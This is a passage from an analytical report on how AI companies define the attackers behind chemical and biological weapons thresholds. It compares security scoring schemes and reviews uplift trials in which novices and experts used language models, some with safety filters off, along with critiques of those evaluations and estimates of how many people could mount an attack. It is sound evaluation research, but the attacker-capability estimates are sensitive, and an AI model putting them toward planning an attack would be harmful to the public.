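An overall rank is a poor guide to uplift because it hides whether an actor lacks skill or resources. With the same numbers, suppose a model gives advice that raises anyone's chance at each skill stage to 90%. On Project A, the graduates' chance of success rises from 19% to 66%. The PhD was ahead of them but gains nothing, because the PhD's chance at each skill stage was already 90%. Now suppose a different model finds cheaper methods that raise the PhD's chance at each resource stage from 40% to 80%. The PhD's chance of success doubles on Project A and becomes eight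 times as high on Project B.

### Points for time and expertise

Computer security has decades of experience with these problems. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators estimate the "attack potential" an attacker would need to break a product. The research project EURO-MILS lists five factors in this estimate: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Expertise runs from layman through proficient and expert to multiple experts. Evaluators assign points for each factor, and the total shows how demanding the attack is.

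This is a single index, and its weights change with the technology. Slides from the industry standards body GlobalPlatform (2026) compare the general method with the one for smartcards and give the lowest and highest points for time and expertise. For smartcards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, and the table uses the points for finding one.

| | General method | Finding an attack on a smartcard |
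|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 0 (layman) to 7 (multiple experts) |
| A layman who needs more than six months | 19 | 6 |
| Multiple experts who need the shortest time listed | 9 | 8 |

On these two factors, the general method rates the layman's long attack as far more demanding than the experts' quick one, while the smartcard method rates the experts' attack slightly higher. The ranking reverses as it did for the PhD and the graduates, but here both sets of weights come from rules that evaluators use. The weight on time also varies within a single smartcard attack, where more than four months of work scores 6 points in the first phase and 10 in the second.

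Scoring the two phases separately is also useful for assessing AI risk. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) notes that once somebody publishes a script for an attack on the internet, people with much less skill can repeat it, even though finding the attack may have taken an expert. A model that found attacks would have a similar effect. However, the evaluator adds the points for the two phases at the end, so the total doesn't show which phase was hard.

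Evaluators also may not divide an attack into smaller steps and add those up. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, forbids this because tools and expertise would be counted several times. An attacker who buys a microscope for the first step still has it for the second. Attack potential measures what an attacker must have, so a tool used in four steps should count once. The PhD example multiplies across steps because it concerns the chance of success, and each step is another opportunity to fail, even if all four use the same microscope.

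The Common Criteria can use points because the evaluator is assessing a particular attack on a particular product. An AI company, however, has to consider many possible projects at once, and it has no list of past attacks to base the weights on.

### Sandia's eight levels

The scale that Duggan and colleagues designed at Sandia has no points. It has eight levels, with Level 1 the most dangerous, and each level has a full profile. Three of the seven attributes describe commitment, namely intensity (how determined the attackers are), stealth and time. The other four are technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access to restricted places or networks. These are four of the eight profiles:

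| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | One to several | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |

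Level 2 has more time and physical knowledge than Level 3 but less knowledge of computers. Against a bank's network, a Level 3 attacker might well be more dangerous. Level 7 has more people and time than Level 6 but less knowledge. Levels 4 and 5 also each exceed the other on some attributes. Of the 28 pairs of levels, six have no clear ranking, even though the designers were free to choose the profiles.

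Duggan and colleagues based the profiles on professional judgement, and they present the order as a general tendency. They expected that some attackers would fit no level and advised analysts to use the most similar one. Using the most similar level is reasonable for warning an electricity company, which mainly needs to know roughly how serious the threat is. It is riskier for a capability threshold, because the attackers who fit no level may be the ones a model helps most.

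They also intended the attributes to be independent, but then list several ways in which one limits another. The rule that more staff means more knowledge fails in their own table, where Level 7 has more staff but less knowledge than Level 6. Their assumption that one person or a handful of people can't have high knowledge excludes highly skilled lone attackers by definition. They base it on the view that such attackers have little capacity to share information or run a research programme.

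Money doesn't affect the level. Duggan and colleagues call it a "multiplier" because it can strengthen other attributes. They leave it out of the profiles because the value of currency changes and is hard to translate into capability. They add that buying knowledge or access can make a group easier to detect, so more money may mean less stealth. Sandia's levels would have trouble separating the lone PhD from the five graduates, because both count as "one to several" technical staff and the graduates' large budget wouldn't appear.

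### Keeping skill and resources apart

STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyberattacks, has separate fields for an attacker's skill and resources. *STIX v2.1* (2021), the specification from OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, explains that the fields are separate because a highly skilled attacker "may have access to very few resources", while someone with minimal skill may have the resources of an organised crime ring.

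The skill field has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. People at the lowest level run tools they don't understand, while experts can find unknown flaws and build tools from scratch. The resource field has six levels: individual, club, contest, team, organisation and government. These levels describe types of group more than amounts of resources. A "club" is a long-lasting group of volunteers and a "contest" is short-lived, but it isn't obvious which has more resources. OASIS doesn't give budgets or headcounts for any level.

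The top levels of the first field also depend on resources as well as skill. OASIS describes innovators as typically well-funded professionals who work in teams, and the strategic level consists of state actors. A lone genius with no money would struggle to rate above "expert" in this field, even though such people are the reason to have two fields.

Separate fields for skill and resources still work much better than a single one for some people. An example would be a security researcher who works alone from home for three months, living on her savings, and who finds unknown flaws and writes her own tools. The table shows where she would fall in STIX and on Sandia's scale.

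| | STIX | Sandia |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expert, fifth of seven levels | Medium at most, because she works alone |
| Resources | Individual, lowest of six levels | One to several staff, weeks to months, money not counted |
| Overall | No overall level | Level 6 of 8 is the closest match |

The STIX entry describes the security researcher as highly skilled but with almost no resources, whereas "Level 6" alone suggests someone in the lower half of the scale. Duggan and colleagues' example of that level is Joseph Konopka, an American who called himself "Dr. Chaos" and recruited followers in an online chat room. His group started fires and vandalised power substations, and he pleaded guilty to six federal crimes in 2002. Defending against him would require very different measures from defending against the researcher, and an AI model would help them in different ways.

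### RAND's operational capacities

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues returned to a single ladder. They wanted to know how well a company would have to protect its models against theft. Their five "operational capacities" are:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. criminal hacking groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the organisations that are best at hacking
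5. the operations to which those organisations give the highest priority

Zhang reports that the second level is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The fifth is comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. From the second level to the fifth, the headcount grows a thousandfold and the maximum budget a hundred-thousandfold, while skill, time and equipment also increase.

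The RAND ladder avoids awkward comparisons because each level is higher than the one below it on every attribute. No level describes an amateur with $5 million, so an analyst would have to judge which of the five reference operations such a person most resembled. That judgement is easier than it would be for weapons in general, because the ladder was built for one task, stealing a model. For that task, the trade-off between money and skill is more or less settled, and a single ranking is easier to defend.

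The gaps between levels on the ladder depend on the task. Attackers who are far apart when they try to break into a server can be much closer together when the secret can leak in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five capacities to the theft of research ideas, which exist in conversations and people's heads as well as in files. The specialists consulted for it thought that human intelligence methods and other routes that don't involve hacking were highly feasible for attackers at all five levels. For example, an amateur who talks to an engineer at a conference may learn something valuable.

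Brass-Gershovich and colleagues responded by defining a separate set of five security levels for ideas. They note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its models and level 2 for its ideas. The list of attackers stays the same, but the defences needed against each attacker depend on what that attacker wants to steal.

Google DeepMind, for one, has used the ladder to reason from one kind of danger to another. In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, which Zhang quotes, it argues that the actors who would probably gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources, and that they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model at RAND's third level. This is plausible on average, but it uses actors' resources for a weapons project to predict their hacking ability. A small group with one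 biologist and one very good hacker would be an exception.

### Test questions for an unspecified user

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI models, don't describe an attacker. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) says that existing approaches "do not account for differentially-capable adversaries". Two models could get the same score, one by answering beginners' questions and the other by answering specialists' questions.

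They also object that benchmarks concentrate on biology, although important parts of a biological attack aren't biological, and that most measure whether answers are right but not whether a traditional search would have found them. A benchmark limited to biology is a good way to test how much a model helps five graduates who lack scientific skill, but it would miss most of the help that a capable biologist with no experience of secrecy or purchasing might want.

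Ackerman and colleagues derive their questions from the tasks that an attack would involve. Their pilot used 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. The 15 specialists who rated one model's answers included microbiologists, biosecurity experts and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. This approach shows which part of a project a model helps with, which is half of what an assessor needs to compare attackers with different weaknesses.

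The pilot is less specific about the other half, which is who is asking. On one of the five rating scales, specialists estimated how likely "a general user" would be to accept the model's answer. Someone with a PhD and a graduate might well react differently to the same answer, so specialists could give this rating twice, once for each kind of user, with little extra work.

*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, tags each prompt with the presumed skill of the person asking (low, medium or high). Developers can use the tag to see whether a model refuses specialists' questions as reliably as beginners'. This is again a single scale, and the published tags don't cover the user's money, laboratory access or colleagues. This omission matters less for a test of refusals than for a test of uplift, because the model receives only the question,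 which usually doesn't reveal the person's resources.

### One decision without one scale

A yes-or-no decision doesn't require a single score. This weakens the strongest practical reason for a single scale, which was that a company has to make one decision. In many countries, for example, a learner must pass both a theory test and a practical test to get a driving licence. The result is a yes or no, but a perfect theory score can't make up for failing the practical test, so nobody has to decide how many theory questions a driving error is worth.

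A capability threshold could similarly use a short list of reference attackers instead of one label. For example, a company could describe a lone researcher with a laboratory and no money, and a funded team with little experience. The model would reach the threshold if it gave significant help to either. The company would have to defend its choice of attackers, but it wouldn't have to decide which was more dangerous.

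Publishing the list would also expose disagreements that a shared label hides. Zhang compares the current situation with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. A study of six major rating agencies found that their ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and that 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies assessed different attributes. Two AI companies that both test whether their models help "moderately skilled" attackers could differ just as much in what they mean by that term without knowing it.

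A short list of threat actors can also cover people who aren't on it. If a model would enable the lone researcher to succeed, it would presumably also enable anyone who has at least as much of every attribute, such as the same researcher with a grant and two colleagues. That inference requires only a partial order, but it doesn't show that the model gives the better-equipped group any uplift, because that group might have succeeded without it.

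## Who stands in for the novice and the expert when models are tested?

Companies can't run their tests on real attackers, so they recruit people to represent a tier of threat actor. A policy can leave open how much a novice has studied or practised, but recruiters must decide which applicants qualify. A study's entry criteria therefore become its working definition of the tier.

### Four groups of novices

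For its January 2024 study, OpenAI recruited novices who closely matched the wording of its safety framework at the time. The framework described people with basic training in a relevant field and gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example. The 50 students recruited had each taken at least one university biology course. As experts, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience.

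Two studies published in February 2026 used other criteria. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully computer-based study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. In all three studies, the control group could use the internet but no language model.

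| Study | Who counted as a novice | Number | Task and time | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Students with at least one university biology course | 50 | Written questions about creating a biological threat | Baseline | 0.25 points out of 10 more accurate, not statistically significant |
| Active Site | Adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques | 153 | Laboratory tasks, 39 sessions of four hours | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% |
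| Scale AI and SecureBio, non-science group | People from fields such as English, philosophy and political science | 10 | Biology questions, mostly up to 1.5 hours each | 5.1% on a virology test | 27.7% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, science group | People with a STEM background who could program in Python | 47 | Coding and design tasks, up to 13 hours | 16.7% on the task with the largest gap | 77.8% |

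Someone could qualify as a novice in one of these studies and be ineligible for another. A biology student who had spent a summer in a laboratory could have joined OpenAI's study but not Active Site's. A film graduate could have joined the Scale AI study but not OpenAI's. Active Site limited hands-on laboratory experience but not education, so it would have admitted a computational biologist with a doctorate but no such experience.

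The groups also differ in how closely they match the companies' tiers. Most of the ten people in the non-science group had less technical training than either OpenAI's or Anthropic's novice. The programmers fit Anthropic's example of an undergraduate STEM degree fairly well, but many may have lacked the "relevant" background that OpenAI requires. About half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, a third from other sciences, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. Most were undergraduates, perhaps because few people with full-time jobs can spend four hours a day in a laboratory for eight weeks.

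In OpenAI's study, using the model raised the PhD biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10, more than it raised the students', but neither increase was statistically significant. Testing only one of the groups would have given a different impression of how much the model helped.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial is the largest public test of whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

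Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial was too small to support firm conclusions. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

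Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, 21 were reached by more people in the model group than in the control group. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included both a small harm and a large benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to treat it as suggestive.

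Even specialists misjudged what novices could do, in both directions. More than half of the control group, working without AI or a teacher, grew cells to the required standard. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor. The other two core tasks proved much harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the whole sequence.

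The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the best models. People may also have become better at using models.

### Why do written tests show larger gains?

In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, described earlier, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement, but the interval they give is for an odds ratio, which is based on the odds of a right answer rather than the share of answers that are right. Their adjusted accuracy figures are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about three and a half. That is still a much larger effect than Active Site found.

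The models can't explain much of this difference, because the two 2026 studies used many of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Knowledge of biology can't explain it either, since the people with English and film degrees gained more than the laboratory participants, half of whom came from biological fields. Skill with AI may have contributed. Some participants in the Scale AI study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, while Active Site gave everyone a four-hour introduction.

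The most important reason seems to be the nature of the task. In a written test, the answer is the finished product, and a participant can copy much of it from the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. The novices sometimes replaced good answers with worse ones. In a laboratory, by contrast, the participant has to turn the answer into living cells or a working sample.

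Some of what the laboratory novices needed was also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups, with and without models, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the study, people with models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

A wrong detail that may lose a few marks in a written plan can make every later step useless in a laboratory. In the cloning task, models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner, but they ordered the correct materials about as often as those without. The core sequence also required success at three tasks, and two of them stopped nearly everyone, so a gain in the third, growing cells, made little difference to the final result.

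Even a written test can show no benefit from a model if both groups start with the same information. On one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main published paper on the method. The control group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Models may usually help partly by finding the right paper. This result is less reliable than the others because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

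Anthropic's later planning tests show that higher scores can coexist with serious mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic included a trial of virology protocols in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, the control group scored 0.27 on average, and Mythos Preview working as an agent had the highest average, 0.68. Participants who used the model still averaged 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

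The companies' thresholds cover every step toward a weapon, but no published trial has tested novices on all of them. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Anthropic's planning trial covered acquisition but ended with a written plan.

### What does an expert's 22% measure?

Researchers who study experts also have to define who counts as one, and they need a human score to compare with the model's. The most widely used human baseline is the average score of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was 22.1% even with internet access.

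The virologists' score of 22% is low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the person has to identify all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 22% of the questions right. The test also uses deliberately difficult questions whose answers people can't easily find online, so the score doesn't mean that virologists fail at four-fifths of their laboratory work.

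The experts also had less time than the novices in the Scale AI study. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The novices with models scored 27.7%, which was above the experts' average, but the experts might have scored higher with the same amount of time.

The gap between experts and the newest models is now so large that extra time can't easily explain it. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56% on the test without human help.

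A test of RNA sequence design uses a different group of experts as its baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes 57 people from "the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market", meaning specialists who apply machine learning to biology. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has collected their results since 2018. Anthropic calls them "candidates", which suggests they were applying for jobs. They spent no more than two or three hours on the task, and Mythos 5 did better than 90% of them at predicting how the sequences would behave.

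Someone could excel at this task and know very little about handling a pathogen, and a virologist might know nothing about machine learning. "Above expert level" therefore refers to different people on the two tests. Both groups are useful comparisons for the skills tested, but neither had to show the full range of skills that a weapon project would require.

### Non-experts with doctorates

Anthropic also uses "non-expert" for highly trained people. In a trial about new chemical agents, seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three others had only the internet. Anthropic calls this a "non-expert PhD exercise" and concludes that "even non-expert users benefitted" from the model. The participants were presumably non-experts in chemical weapons, but a reader who saw only the conclusion might think they had little training in chemistry.

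The label matters because a chemist with a doctorate can check a model's arithmetic, recognise an impossible reaction and decide which of its ideas deserve attention. Anthropic reports errors in these areas, including calculations that people had to verify by hand. It also found that users with more expertise got more from the model. The trial is good evidence about trained chemists working in an unfamiliar branch of their field, but weak evidence about graduates in other subjects.

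The comparison group also had only three people, so one unusually able or distracted chemist could change the apparent uplift considerably.

In another trial, five teams developed plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. Anthropic calls these "non-expert teams" too. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic does not mention any teams that worked without the model, so the uplift is based on the participants' own estimates of what they would have managed without it.

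The Mythos 5 evaluation has many stand-ins for experts but apparently none for the graduates in Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1. For that threshold, Anthropic relied partly on virology tests that the model completed by itself and on assessments by specialists. It already applies the CB-1 safeguards by default unless strong evidence shows that a model doesn't need them, so it has little practical reason to run another trial with novices. Without one, the public has much less information about how current models affect people with only a basic background.

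Anthropic took a small step in this direction with Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly newer model. For the first time, it asked its own STEM fellows to try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. Graders considered the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions, so they weren't ideal stand-ins for beginners either.

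### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. The company tested this more directly by giving generalists and specialists the same problem. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. The task was defensive but required similar planning and research skills. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on either resistance to rice blast or the fungus that causes the disease. The other three were general microbiologists.

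Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

With only six teams, chance could easily produce this order. If specialist knowledge made no difference at all, generalists would take the top two places in one out of every five such exercises:

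3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

The result is therefore poor evidence that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. It is consistent with a small difference between them, although six teams are too few to rule out a substantial advantage for specialists.

Even a small difference doesn't show that the model caused it. Every team had the model, and Anthropic describes no teams that worked without it. The specialists might have won easily without AI, in which case the model closed a large gap. Or the generalists might have done just as well after two days of reading, in which case there was little to close. A design with four kinds of team would separate these possibilities:

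| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Not tested | Tested |
| Generalists | Not tested | Tested |

Comparing generalists who have the model with specialists who don't would best show whether the model can substitute for expertise. Anthropic's exercise compared the two groups only after both had received the same help.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still noticed some technical problems that the generalists missed, including a conflict between resistance genes that the model hadn't pointed out. Together, the exercises suggest that specialists keep a modest advantage on this task when everybody has a model.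 Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they hadn't tried it without one.

The exercises also paired each biologist with an expert at getting good work out of a language model, a skill that CB-2 doesn't mention. Anthropic says that this expertise often matters and that the model's performance falls quickly when people direct it badly. A real team of microbiologists without such a partner might do considerably worse.

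Anthropic also asks individual specialists to rate the help they receive on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 1 means help comparable to a specialist with one or two years of experience, 3 means a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means a world leader. These ratings measure the quality of the help more than its effect on the person using it. Specialists can also disagree widely. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 at about 3 and a third gave it 0, so an average of about 2 would match none of their ratings.

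Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological evaluations.

### When does a test support reassurance?

In a 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes about AI risk, objected to how OpenAI had used multiple-choice tests. OpenAI had said that its o1-preview model couldn't meaningfully help novices make weapons, because making them required hands-on laboratory skills that models couldn't replace. Righetti argued that a simpler test supports such a claim only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it.

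In his view, none of OpenAI's three tests met both conditions. On a test of correcting laboratory instructions, the final model scored 81%, about the same as experts with internet access, who scored 79%. On a test of practical knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI published no human score for comparison. It did worse than experts only on a test about joining pieces of DNA, where it scored 39% and they scored 60%. But the experts had specialised software, and the questions were designed to test how well a model helps professional biologists, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a novice.

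Righetti also pointed out that a person and a model can do better together than you would expect from the model's score alone. OpenAI had reported that novices scored 20–30% on an earlier set of long biology questions with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. A month later, it reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0%. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between.

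OpenAI has a partial defense against Righetti's criticism. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview DNA software, the model's score on the DNA test didn't clearly improve, so lack of tools may not have been the main problem. OpenAI was also developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory and presented the written tests as early indicators. A later trial by Active Site, on which Righetti was a senior author, makes OpenAI's conclusion look more plausible, because if the stronger models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help in a laboratory, o1-preview probably didn't give them much more. Righetti's objection to the evidence still stands, because OpenAI could have reached the right conclusion from tests that didn't establish it.

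Ho and Berg (2025) reach a related conclusion about eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They argue that a low score on a good written test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. By mid-2025, models had reached or passed expert scores on most of the public tests, so the tests were becoming less reassuring.

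Ho and Berg also found that companies published too little for outsiders to interpret many results. Anthropic, for example, said that a fivefold improvement in its two-day planning trial would indicate significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so participants with the model would have needed 125%, which was impossible if the highest possible score was 100%. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg doubted that keeping it secret did much to prevent misuse, although they accepted that some details of the scoring could be dangerous.

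Sceptics of biological risk object instead that written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg think this is partly right, but reply that virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, that many people already have access to laboratories, and that physical trials are expensive to run for every new model. Ho and Berg conclude that the evidence didn't show that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

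Active Site's trial later dealt with part of the sceptics' objection by testing hands-on work. It didn't test access, because it gave everyone a laboratory. Before the results came out, Ho and Berg had warned that a laboratory trial could overstate uplift if it supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if real attackers had more time and determination than the participants.

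### How do participants differ from attackers?

Study participants are paid and have agreed to take part, but an attacker may care far more about succeeding. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most of the written-task participants in the Scale AI study were staff on hourly pay with no reward for doing well. Someone as persistent as Breivik would be unusual among the participants in either study.

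Attackers can also study whenever they like and choose a project that suits them. Active Site's participants weren't allowed to read about the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and everyone had the same goals. A mechanic who wanted to do harm might give up on biology after a week and build something he understood. Assigning everyone the same task makes the comparison between groups fair, but it may underestimate what people can do when they choose projects that suit their skills.

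Other differences made the participants' work easier than an attacker's. They had a safe, well-stocked laboratory, a list of materials guaranteed to include what they needed, and no reason to hide. An attacker might have to spend most of their time getting equipment without attracting attention. Active Site's participants also knew that the researchers considered the tasks possible. Without that assurance, an attacker may abandon a workable plan after several failures.

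These differences don't all affect uplift in the same direction. Greater determination might help attackers with and without a model about equally, leaving uplift unchanged. Secrecy could increase uplift, because someone who can't consult a colleague may have more use for a model's advice. A lack of equipment could reduce it, because an attacker without a laboratory can do little with good advice.

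A company wants to know whether a few unusually capable or persistent people would succeed, but a trial with a few dozen participants mainly measures typical performance. Five people in Active Site's control group completed the core tasks without AI. Researchers could learn a lot by studying how those five differed from the other 71, though they would need a larger group to be confident of any pattern.

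Most of the specialists interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* said they worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A resentful virologist with a doctorate already has most of the skills the laboratory participants lacked, and would start with a much better chance of success. This person might also benefit from help with secrecy, purchasing or choosing a target, which most tests cover less thoroughly than laboratory science. But according to the same article, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare.

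The virologists in the published tests mostly answer questions without AI or judge a model's answers. A more direct test would give virologists a harmless project that included planning and purchasing as well as laboratory work. Half of them would have a model, and the other half would have only their usual tools and colleagues.

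## How does the wording become assumptions in a threat model?

To estimate how much a model adds to the risk of an attack, an analyst has to turn a threshold's wording into assumptions they can count or test. Anthropic has used the phrase "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" since October 2024. A reader can trace the phrase from the policy to the safeguards through Anthropic's later documents and one outside attempt to put numbers on the group it describes.

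### The assumptions Anthropic wrote down in 2024

Anthropic (2024) first used the phrase in a threshold for models that could significantly help such people "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its stated reason was that such a model could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Because the concern was how many people could attack, it matters how many people the phrase covers.

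In an appendix, Anthropic explained how it would judge whether a model had reached the threshold. It would compare what attackers could achieve using full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had "no initial specialized expertise" but did have funding and up to a year to spend on the project.

The condition about expertise sets the upper limit that the phrase lacks, so a professor of microbiology no longer counts as someone with a basic background. The word "initial" means the attacker can learn during the year. A recent biology graduate is a less clear case, because three years of courses on cells and microbes might or might not count as specialised.

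Anthropic gives no figure for the funding, so we can safely infer only that money isn't the main obstacle. It allowed for more skill with AI. Its staff would test versions of the model without safety training and consider how much the results improved with resources a realistic attacker might have, including "expert prompting". The imagined attacker could therefore be a beginner in biology but an expert at getting answers out of a model.

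The appendix also changed the task. The main text required the model to help people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, but the appendix required only help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one.

In its footnotes, Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. Its list of the capabilities that would lead to stronger safeguards was confidential, so outsiders could read what Anthropic assumed about the attacker but not what help the model would have to give.

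The current CB-1 threshold uses the same phrase but states none of these assumptions. Anthropic may still assume that the attacker has a year and some funding when it assesses a model, but a reader can't tell from the threshold.

### How many people have a basic technical background?

Anthropic's policy has never specified how many people a threat actor might include. But in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This size limit would exclude Aum Shinrikyo.

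For people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, he starts with the 435,000 who graduate in the United States each year. He counts 25 years' worth of graduates instead of the 45 or so in a working life, because STEM degrees used to be rarer and may have taught less relevant skills. He assumes that 60% could afford the equipment, which experts price at between $10,000 and $100,000, and multiplies by 3.5 to get from the United States to the world:

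435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 23 million

Righetti puts the number at about 20 million, with a plausible range of 10 to 40 million. He uses similar steps to estimate that about 150,000 people have a PhD in laboratory biology and 200 million others have neither qualification but could find the money.

The 60% corresponds to the word "funding" in Anthropic's appendix. Anthropic assumes its attacker has funding, but anyone counting attackers has to exclude people without it, which here removes 40% of graduates. Astronomers and biologists count equally, as in Anthropic's example.

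Estimating what these people could do without AI is much harder. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. He also surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong track records, and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. His best guess is that 1% of STEM graduates and 20% of the PhD biologists would succeed in a working laboratory if they tried.

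That guess depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that the number still at work roughly halves each time the duration doubles. Of the people who put in a month, about 1/*t* remain after *t* months, which is a third after three months and a twelfth after a year. He drew on terrorist case studies and his survey, and checked the curve against data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The estimate is very uncertain, and anywhere from 2% to 30% could last a year.

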